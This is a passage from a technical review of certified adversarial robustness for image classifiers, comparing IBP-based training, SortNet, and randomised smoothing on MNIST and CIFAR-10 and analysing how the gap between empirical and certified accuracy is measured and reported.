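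A teacher with higher clean accuracy doesn't help the student. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers at 8/255, and the one in the table was the least accurate on clean images. Another had 78.71% clean accuracy but only 35.93% under AutoAttack. Its student was worse than the one in the table on all three scores, with 53.17% clean and 35.21% certified accuracy.

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than every CTBENCH method in all four settings. It leads by 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 points at 8/255. The lead at 8/255 is small but seems repeatable, since three runs averaged 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15.

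AD-CERT's advantage over CC-DIST is less certain. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods at 2/255 with the same code and settings, certified accuracy was 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-DIST. But De Palma's own CC-DIST networks averaged 64.43%, so most of that difference probably comes from settings that suited AD-CERT better. With each method at its own settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.65 points higher than CC-DIST's, but its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

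### Comparing whole fronts

Many comparisons in this field have the same difficulty, because each method usually appears as a single network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network of the same method beats on one score without losing on the other. They looked for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the usual seven-layer network:

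1. A search program picks a full set of training settings, including the learning rate, the training radius, the length of the slow increase in ε, and α or its equivalent.
2. It trains a network and measures clean accuracy and the accuracy that fast bounds can certify.
3. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the settings that it expects to extend the front most.
4. It runs 100 trials from each of three random starts, or 300 trials per method and benchmark, and merges the three fronts.
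5. A complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, then checks the networks on the merged front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks are nearly identical, it checks only one of them.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two networks from each front. Kaulen and colleagues chose these networks to compare with published results.

| Method | 2/255, higher clean, % | 2/255, higher certified, % | 8/255, higher clean, % | 8/255, higher certified, % |
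|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP have about 8 to 11 points more clean accuracy and 8 to 9 points more certified accuracy than IBP. At 8/255, plain IBP is close to the newest methods. Its network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy is 1.1 points behind AD-CERT in clean accuracy and 0.75 points behind in certified accuracy.

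At 8/255, too, little of the progress since 2018 came from mixing in attacks. The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues had 49.49% clean and 32.04% certified accuracy. AD-CERT is about four points better on both scores, but retuned IBP gains about three of those points without an attack. Much of that three-point gain may come from changes to the architecture and starting weights, as well as from tuning.

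Some of the clean accuracy that IBP seemed to lose at 8/255 was lost because of earlier tuning. Gowal and colleagues had moved gradually from the clean loss to the IBP loss, but later work largely dropped this transition. Kaulen and colleagues found that it was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, often together with a longer increase in ε. At 8/255, their IBP network has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than the CTBENCH network, with nearly the same certified accuracy (35.35% compared with 35.28%).

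At 8/255, it is safer to call the methods nearly tied than to rank them. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are best for high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. In the table, however, SABR has the highest clean accuracy (56.06%) and IBP has the highest certified accuracy (35.35%). The full fronts contain other networks, but many of the differences are small. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three random seeds, the standard deviations reached about half a percentage point, and some networks no longer belonged on the front.

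The search ranked networks by fast bounds, so at 2/255 it may have missed networks with loose bounds that branch and bound would have certified. For MTL-IBP at that budget, the rank correlation between the fast result and the complete verifier's result was only 0.33 across ten networks. At 8/255 it was between 0.84 and 1 for the four methods. If the search did miss such networks, the true lead of the combined methods at 2/255 is larger than the table shows.

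Long verification added little to these comparisons. When the time limit was cut from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the CIFAR-10 fronts still contained mostly the same networks, and the time needed to verify SABR's front at 2/255 fell from 1,585 hours to 227.

On MNIST at 0.3, the search found no substantial improvement on published results for any method. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, the retuned IBP network certified 94.00% of images with 98.52% clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP certified 93.73% with 98.66%. SABR certified 93.43% and had up to 98.77% clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues think that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on this benchmark, and they advise against treating small gains there as progress.

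### Tuning on the test set

Most of the figures above are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When the best of several hundred networks is chosen this way, part of its score will come from a chance fit to those images. De Palma and colleagues and the CTBENCH study both chose settings this way. Kaulen and colleagues did too in their main comparison, in order to match earlier work.

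To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set were better throughout for all four methods, and at 8/255 they were better almost everywhere. Choosing networks on the test set may not explain the whole difference, because holding out images leaves fewer to train on, which can also lower accuracy.

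Tuning should distort comparisons between methods less than the scores themselves, since it raises every method's score. But it may help some methods more than others, because some have more settings to tune and some groups run more trials. Unequal tuning could explain a lead of half a point at 8/255, but not a lead of nine points at 2/255.

### How much clean accuracy comes back at each budget

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap in clean accuracy between a network trained with IBP and one trained with PGD is closed by a combined method. For each setting, the table uses the combined method with the highest clean accuracy among those that certify at least as many images as IBP, to within 0.1 points. The IBP figures come from Kaulen and colleagues' retuning, except for MNIST at 0.1, where they come from CTBENCH. The PGD figures also come from CTBENCH.

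| Setting | PGD, clean % | IBP, clean / certified, % | Combined method, clean / certified, % | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.87 / 98.26 | CC-IBP, 99.30 / 98.43 | 72% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.55 / 93.89 | AD-CERT, 98.85 / 93.98 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 71.40 / 55.54 | SABR, 81.96 / 64.11 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 | 52.59 / 35.09 | CC-DIST, 55.18 / 35.05 | 10% |

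On both datasets, the combined methods close a much smaller share of the gap at the larger budget. The MNIST shares are rough, because the whole gap is less than one point and 0.3 points is only 30 images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR regains more than ten points of clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy by 8.6 points. At 8/255, CC-DIST matches IBP's certified accuracy but regains only 2.6 points of clean accuracy, leaving more than 23 points of the gap.

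Results on TinyImageNet suggest that the benefit of combining attacks with bounds depends more on the size of the budget than on the difficulty of the images. TinyImageNet is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10, but its usual budget is only 1/255. At that budget, CC-DIST reaches 43.86% clean and 27.61% certified accuracy, compared with 34.24% and 20.79% for retuned IBP. None of these four studies trained networks on SVHN.

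## Do other network designs and certificates do better at large budgets?

None of the ReLU networks described so far certifies more than 36% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Networks built from ℓ∞ distances certify about 40% at that budget, but fewer than ReLU networks at 2/255. Randomised smoothing, which changes the proof instead of the network, does well at 2/255 but badly at 8/255.

### A neuron that measures distance

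An ordinary neuron adds up its weighted inputs, so small changes in many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the sum with a distance:

u(x) = max over j of |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b.

The neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its weight, plus a constant b. With weights w = (0.5, 0.6), b = 0 and inputs (0.2, 0.7), the differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is 0.3. If each input moves by up to 0.05, each difference also changes by at most 0.05, and the output stays between 0.25 and 0.35. The next layer therefore receives values that have moved by at most 0.05, so its outputs also move by at most 0.05, and the same holds for every later layer. A function whose output never changes by more than its input is called 1-Lipschitz.

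The certificate takes one line. Within the ball, the correct logit can fall by at most ε and any other logit can rise by at most ε, so the label cannot change if

margin > 2ε.

One run of the network gives the margin for an image, and half that margin is a certified radius. Certifying the image at 8/255 therefore requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

An ordinary layer is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ distance if the absolute weights of each neuron sum to at most 1, but this restricts the network too much. Suppose a network must detect whether any of d black-or-white pixels is white. Taking the maximum pixel value solves this task with a robust radius of 1/2. A neuron that treats all pixels alike can give each one a weight of at most 1/d, so a single white pixel raises its output by only 1/d. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues,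 2022) proves that no network built from such layers can guarantee a radius above 1/(2d) on tasks of this kind, whatever 1-Lipschitz functions its neurons apply. For 784 pixels, that is about 0.0006. A distance neuron with every weight and the constant set to −1 computes the maximum exactly.

A two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron per training image can also reproduce the nearest-image classifier from the separation argument. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that such a network can certify a whole training set if its classes are far enough apart. The three-point theorem shows that IBP has no such guarantee for ReLU networks. Like the separation argument, the distance-network proof covers only images whose labels are already known.

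### From distance networks to SortNet

Distance networks are hard to train because the gradient reaches only the input that differs most from its weight. The original method therefore replaced the maximum with a smoother formula, (Σ|xⱼ − wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and raised p from 8 to 1,000 during training. But at p = 8, a six-layer network can amplify a change in its input by a factor of up to about 568, so early in training a margin of 2ε doesn't guarantee robustness at budget ε. With the original loss, only 1.62% of the CIFAR-10 training images had the target margin at the end of training.

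The 2021 follow-up used cross-entropy early in training and then shifted to a loss that increases the margins of correctly classified images. With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06% at 8/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30% at 8/255.

SortNet, introduced in the 2022 paper, uses all the differences instead of only the largest. Each neuron sorts them from largest to smallest and gives the k-th one a weight of (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). With ρ = 0.25, the first three weights are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05. Setting ρ = 0 gives the distance neuron again. The weights sum to at most 1 and no sorted value can change by more than ε, so the same certificate applies.

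Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training slow, so SortNet drops each input with probability ρ and takes the largest remaining difference. It takes the k-th largest difference when that one is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). On average, this gives the correct weighted sum.

### Ahead at 8/255, behind at 2/255

The table compares these networks with plain IBP from CTBENCH and with AD-CERT, which has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU methods. Each entry lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. "SortNet + MLP" adds two ordinary layers on top of SortNet and uses IBP to certify them.

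| Network | MNIST 0.1, % | MNIST 0.3, % | CIFAR-10 2/255, % | CIFAR-10 8/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Distance network (2021) | 98.93 / 97.95 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
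| SortNet + MLP | – | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 |

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 5.4 points higher than that of the best ReLU network in its paper's comparison (34.97%) and 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT's. The SortNet figures are the best of eight runs, but the median certified accuracy at 8/255 was still 40.08%. At 2/255, even the better SortNet variant is 8 points below AD-CERT in certified accuracy and 11 points below in clean accuracy.

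At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies more images than plain SortNet because its network is robust on more of them. A better verifier would not close the gap, since SortNet's one-line certificate already proves 56.67% accuracy and no verifier could certify more than the 57.03% that SortNet kept under a 100-step PGD attack.

The order reverses because ReLU networks lose much more accuracy as the budget grows. From 2/255 to 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy falls by 25.5 points and its certified accuracy by 29.2, while SortNet's fall by 11.1 and 16.3. SortNet has the same limit on its sensitivity at every budget, so the limit lowers its accuracy even when the budget is tiny. A ReLU network can respond more sharply at 2/255, where branch and bound can still prove robustness, but at 8/255 training has to restrict its weights. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the Lipschitz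 property helps little at a small budget, while the network is still difficult to train.

Architecture probably contributes to the deficit at 2/255. Plain SortNet is fully connected, so unlike a convolutional network it has no built-in way to recognise the same shape in different parts of a photograph. A convolutional version might do better, but the CIFAR-10 results don't include one.

The ReLU networks' ceiling of about 36% probably comes from combining ReLU networks with interval bounds, since the result at 8/255 shows that the images do not impose it. SortNet is also much larger, with 121 million parameters, but widening IBP networks had little effect at this budget. On MNIST at 0.3, where IBP training loses little accuracy, SortNet has no advantage.

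SortNet doesn't recover the lost clean accuracy, however. At 8/255 it reaches 54.84%, which is close to the best ReLU networks with certificates and about 24 points below the PGD-trained network in CTBENCH.

### Recent Lipschitz networks are built for ℓ2

Recent work on Lipschitz networks has focused on ℓ2 perturbations, which are measured by Euclidean length. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that mostly keep each weight matrix orthogonal or close to it. An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters.

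Preserving the Euclidean length of a change doesn't limit its ℓ∞ size, the size of its largest entry, very well. Rotating the change (ε, ε) by 45 degrees gives (1.41ε, 0), which increases the largest entry by 41%. With d inputs, the largest entry can grow by a factor of √d.

An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a much smaller radius. If all d pixel values change by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d, so the ℓ2 radius must be at least ε√d to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

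| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Pixel values, d | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,072 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 3,072 | 3.48 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 |

The larger ℓ2 ball contains many changes that exceed the ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 can change three pixel values from 0 to 1.

BRONet-L, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), shows how much converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ certificate can understate robustness. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 81.6%, and it certifies 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an ℓ∞ budget of 1.95/255. Its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 is much higher, at 68.8%. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack is 21.0%, so its certified accuracy would be far below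 SortNet's even with a perfect ℓ∞ certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes any classifier more stable by running it on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and taking a vote. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual procedure to a group of networks. For a single network, the procedure works as follows.

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify a few noisy copies and take the most common label.
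2. Classify many more noisy copies, perhaps 100,000, and count how often that label appears.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit p on the label's true probability, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the label with a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, which converts to about 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10. Reaching 8/255 with the same noise requires p of about 0.99975, so the network can give a different label on at most about one noisy copy in 4,000.

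The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.8σ. Certifying a budget of 2/255 therefore requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.11, and a budget of 8/255 requires at least 0.46. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 requires at least 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white.

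Published accuracy falls accordingly as the budget grows. In their 2021 comparison, Zhang and colleagues list a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with 78.8% clean and 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255, well above SortNet and close to AD-CERT. At 8/255, the best smoothed classifier they list has 52.3% clean and 25.2% certified accuracy, and at 16/255 certified accuracy is 10%, no better than guessing. On MNIST, the 2022 paper lists a certified accuracy of only about 12% at a budget of 0.1.

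At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, converting to ℓ2 makes certification impossible for most digits. A typical digit is about 9.4 from an all-black image in ℓ2 distance. Since pixel values are never negative, two such digits from different classes can be at most 13.3 apart, and the image halfway between them is within 6.7 of both. Certifying both at the ℓ2 radius of 8.4 that the conversion requires would give that image two labels. IBP can certify about 94% of test digits at this budget because it works with the ℓ∞ ball directly.

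### Dimension barriers and other kinds of noise

According to Zhang and colleagues, three groups proved in 2020 that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates for radii larger than a constant times 1/√d, even with different noise chosen to avoid the conversion. On CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 0.018, or 4.6/255, and on MNIST it is 0.036. These are not exact cut-offs, because the limit also depends on the constant, but the limit shrinks as images gain pixels.

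*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists several noise distributions with their certified radii. For one, the density falls exponentially with the largest entry of the noise, and the ℓ∞ radius is λ ln(1/(2(1 − p))), where λ sets the scale. The formula doesn't contain d, but the noise grows with d because its largest entry is typically about dλ. To certify 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 unanimous votes, λ must be about 0.0035. The largest entry is then about 11, and the standard deviation at each pixel is about 6, compared with 0.46 for normal noise. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that converting the ℓ2 certificate from normal noise gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results for smoothing.

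Hong and colleagues instead use different amounts of noise on different pixels, and report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. This stretches the certified region, allowing larger changes where the noise is stronger. For an ordinary ball, the guaranteed radius is the usual radius times the smallest noise multiplier of any pixel, so a larger region doesn't necessarily mean a larger certified budget when every pixel has the same limit.

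Another option is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. This can raise p by making the votes more consistent, but it doesn't change the radius formula. At 8/255, the diffusion model would still have to recover the image from noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46.

### What each certificate promises

The last two columns give clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

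| Method | Guarantee | What it certifies | Work to certify one image | 2/255, % | 8/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT with a complete verifier | Certain | The network itself | Often minutes | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet margin | Certain | The network itself | One run of the network | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| Randomised smoothing | Holds with a chosen confidence | The vote over noisy copies | About 100,000 runs | 78.8 / 62.6 | 52.3 / 25.2 |

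A smoothing certificate can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. At 99.9% confidence, up to about ten in 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate also covers only the vote, so the original network, classifying an image once, may still fail on a slightly altered image. None of the three certificates shows that a new image's label is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, and a network can be wrong throughout the ball.

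The methods need very different amounts of computation. SortNet certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in eight seconds, while exact verification of a COLT network took about 100,000 seconds (more than a day). A ReLU network can classify an image in one run without a certificate, but smoothing needs hundreds to thousands of runs for each prediction, which Zhang and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use.

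## How large is the gap between empirical and certified accuracy, and how is it reported?

Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so researchers often summarize the state of the field by the gap between them. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) refers to "a large gap between certifiable and empirical robustness". This could mean two things. The within-network gap is a network's adversarial accuracy minus its own certified accuracy. The between-network gap is the best adversarial accuracy of any network minus the best certified accuracy of any network, usually a different one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every certified network in CTBENCH has a within-network gap below one point, but the between-network gap is about seven points.

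### Within one network

An image falls into the within-network gap if the attack fails to change its label and the verifier fails to prove that the label is safe. Either the image is vulnerable and the attack missed an adversarial example, or it is robust and the verifier missed a proof. The gap is therefore a sum:

within-network gap = (adversarial accuracy − true robust accuracy) + (true robust accuracy − certified accuracy).

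Neither term can be negative, but nobody can calculate them separately without resolving the undecided images. MTL-IBP has 328 such images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the networks that Mao and colleagues trained.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
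| CROWN-IBP | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| SABR | 0.07 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| TAPS | 0.06 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| STAPS | 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.43 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.07 | 0.65 | 3.28 | 0.61 |
| PGD | up to 98.97 | up to 93.83 | up to 72.41 | up to 35.93 |

Among certified training methods on CIFAR-10, the gap is smallest for IBP and CROWN-IBP, which train on bounds alone. It is largest for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the IBP loss has a weight of only 0.01. AD-CERT, which uses the same weight, has a similar gap of 3.31 points at 2/255 and 0.85 points at 8/255. For PGD training, the gap is nearly the whole adversarial accuracy, because the verifier can prove robustness for almost none of the images.

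### Why a small gap can go with poor accuracy

The gap measures how much uncertainty remains about a network's robustness, not how robust the network is. A program that always answers "cat" has a gap of zero, since its clean, adversarial and certified accuracies are equal. The IBP network at 8/255 has a gap of 0.20 points, but it is robust on at most 35.48% of the images.

Certified training narrows the gap by producing networks with few unstable neurons, which are easier both to verify and to attack. Branch and bound has fewer cases to split, and gradient steps find the worst image more easily. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is why a single-step attack often works as well as a stronger one during certified training. The restrictions that make a network easy to verify also lower its clean accuracy, so a very small gap can be a sign that the network is over-restricted.

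Conversely, a network can have lower certified accuracy without being less robust. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with AD-CERT and CC-DIST using the same settings at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher, but CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%). The gap between AutoAttack and certified accuracy was 10.17 points for CC-DIST and 3.18 for AD-CERT. AD-CERT's network was clearly easier to certify, but these results don't show which network was more robust.

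Some of the early progress in verified error also came mainly from a narrower gap between PGD error and verified error. Gowal and colleagues compare IBP with a method by Xiao and colleagues that trains networks to have fewer unstable neurons. On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the earlier method had a PGD error of 7.95% and a verified error of 19.32%, while IBP had 6.12% and 8.05%. The gap shrank from 11.37 points to 1.93, which accounts for 9.44 points of the 11.27-point drop in verified error. The drop in PGD error accounts for the other 1.83. The comparison is approximate, because the architectures and attack settings may differ.

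### One network at rising budgets

For a given network, the gap between empirical and certified accuracy grows as the test radius increases, as it does for the large MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP at 0.4.

| Test radius | PGD error, % | Verified error, % | Gap, points | Gap as a share of verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.90 | 4.48 | 0.58 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 6.12 | 8.05 | 1.93 | 24% |
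| 0.4 | 10.34 | 14.88 | 4.54 | 31% |

As the perturbation radius grows, it gets harder both to find adversarial examples and to prove that none exist. At a radius of 0.3, solver timeouts account for at most 0.58 percentage points of verified error on the small networks trained with Wong and colleagues' relaxation. If timeouts were equally rare on the large IBP network, most of the gap between its empirical and certified accuracy would come from adversarial examples that PGD missed. But timeouts were probably more common on that network, because it has about 28 times as many hidden neurons.

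In CTBENCH, by contrast, MTL-IBP's gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the budget grows, from 3.28 points at 2/255 to 0.61 at 8/255. The two figures come from separate networks, trained with IBP loss weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and the higher weight makes the second network much easier to verify. AD-CERT also raises its weight at the larger budget, and Melis and colleagues needed about three days to certify its network at 2/255 but only ten hours at 8/255.

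### Between networks

The between-network gap can be split into two parts:

between-network gap = (best adversarial accuracy − adversarial accuracy of the best certified network) + within-network gap of the best certified network.

A better verifier can reduce only the within-network part. The table shows this split for CTBENCH, where all networks for a dataset have the same architecture.

| Setting | Best adversarial accuracy, % | Best certified accuracy, % | Between-network gap, points | Difference in adversarial accuracy, points | Within-network gap, points |
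|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD, 98.97 | TAPS, 98.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC, 95.02 | TAPS, 93.95 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC, 72.42 | MTL-IBP, 64.41 | 8.01 | 4.73 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC, 42.48 | MTL-IBP, 35.41 | 7.07 | 6.46 | 0.61 |

A perfect verifier could close at most 41% of the between-network gap at 2/255 and at most 9% at 8/255. Closing most of the gap at 8/255 therefore requires training a more robust network that can still be verified. This assumes that the adversarial accuracies are accurate, but EDAC's true robust accuracy could be lower than 42.48%, in which case a stronger attack on its network would shrink the gap.

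On CIFAR-10, the between-network gap is slightly smaller in percentage points at the larger budget, but it grows from 11% to 17% of the best adversarial accuracy. Claims about how the gap changes with the budget should therefore specify the unit.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues use "error gap" differently, for the difference in clean or robust error between certified and adversarial training. They measure both robust errors with an attack, not a verifier, so their robust error gap corresponds to the column for the difference in adversarial accuracy. They found that this gap grew steadily with the budget under ℓ2 perturbations, and report that a lack of training data did not explain the growth.

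The choice of adversarially trained network can change the gap more than the choice of verifier. The PGD network in CTBENCH, trained for 240 passes through the data, has 35.93% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, only 0.52 points above MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues also trained a PGD network for 30 passes, and it reached 42.55% under AutoAttack, which widens the gap to 7.14 points. The near-tie between PGD training and certified training at this budget therefore seems to depend on a PGD schedule that was far from the best.

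Changing the architecture affects the between-network gap even more. SortNet, which is built from sorted distances, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, 2.16 points below the 42.55% empirical accuracy of the PGD network with the short schedule. But the wide 34-layer TRADES network from 2019 had 56.61% accuracy under PGD, 16.2 points above SortNet and 20.8 above AD-CERT. Large networks trained on extra generated images widen the gap further. Estimates of the gap at a single budget can thus range from about 2 points to more than 20, depending on which networks are compared.

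### Time limits and undecided images

If a verifier runs out of time on an image, researchers usually count the image as vulnerable. This keeps certified accuracy a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, but verified error then includes some images that may be robust. More time can only raise certified accuracy and narrow the gap between a network's empirical and certified accuracy.

Time limits per image differ between papers, from 600 seconds in the 2018 sweep to 1,000 seconds in CTBENCH. Melis and colleagues also allowed 1,000 seconds, with at most 400 for branch and bound. They first discarded images that the network misclassified, then ran AutoAttack, and sent only the images on which the attack failed to a series of increasingly precise verifiers. This order saves time because the verifiers skip images that the attack has already shown to be vulnerable. It also ensures that every certified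 image counts towards adversarial accuracy.

### Dashes and "≈0"

A dash in the verified column of the 2018 tables means that no verified bound is given, not that every image was vulnerable. The adversarially trained MNIST network has a PGD error of 3.73% at 0.3 and a dash for verified error, so its true robust error could be anywhere from 3.73% to 100%. By contrast, the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has a verified error of 100.00%, which needed no proof because PGD had already succeeded on every image.

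The "≈0" in CTBENCH is based on only ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. If those images were a random sample, a network with 26% certified accuracy would produce this result about one time in twenty.

De Palma's tests on 500 images support the entry for CIFAR-10. But on TinyImageNet at 1/255, he certified 17.4% of images for an adversarially trained network, while CTBENCH lists "≈0" for its PGD and EDAC networks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a network with 17.4% certified accuracy has about a 15% chance of having none of ten random images certified. Some adversarially trained networks may therefore have a much smaller within-network gap than "≈0" implies.

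### Attack strength

A weak attack overstates a network's adversarial accuracy and so widens the gap between that figure and the network's certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues tested their large CIFAR-10 network, trained with IBP for a perturbation budget of 8/255, against attacks of two strengths.

| Attack | PGD error, % | Verified error, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, no restarts | 60.1 | 67.96 | 7.9 |
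| 200 steps, 10 restarts | 65.23 | 67.96 | 2.7 |

Both rows use the same network and verifier. The stronger attack removes almost two thirds of the gap because it succeeds on vulnerable images that the weaker attack missed. A reader who saw only the weaker attack's result might wrongly conclude that the verifier was much too conservative.

CTBENCH tested its certified networks with PGD and the complete verifier's own search, a combination that Mao and colleagues consider slightly stronger in that setting than AutoAttack. If the combination is stronger, it narrows the gap between each network's adversarial and certified accuracy, but it can slightly widen the difference in adversarial accuracy between these networks and EDAC's, which was tested only with AutoAttack.

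A small gap between one network's empirical and certified accuracy is reliable if both are measured on the same images, but a large gap may only reflect a weak attack or verifier. When the two accuracies come from different networks, even a small gap can mislead, because a badly trained adversarial baseline can make the gap look too small.

### Fast bounds and complete verification

The choice of verifier can change the gap between a network's adversarial and certified accuracy far more than the choice of attack does. Mao and colleagues certified the same six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with IBP bounds, with CROWN-IBP bounds and with a complete verifier. The gaps below are each network's adversarial accuracy minus its certified accuracy, in percentage points.

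| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.36 | 2.42 | 0.17 |
| SABR | 53.44 | 20.77 | 1.95 |
| TAPS | 34.40 | 12.48 | 1.35 |
| STAPS | 65.37 | 35.17 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 67.07 | 44.38 | 3.28 |

The ranking of the training methods also changes with the verification method. The IBP network has the highest certified accuracy with IBP bounds, and the CROWN-IBP network has the highest with CROWN-IBP bounds. MTL-IBP ranks last with both but first with the complete verifier. A comparison based on fast bounds can therefore favour networks trained on those bounds.

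The choice between modern complete verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared two of them, MN-BAB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10 and got different results for only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. Both verifiers use branch and bound and are likely to run out of time on the same difficult cases, so their agreement doesn't show that the images neither could certify are vulnerable.

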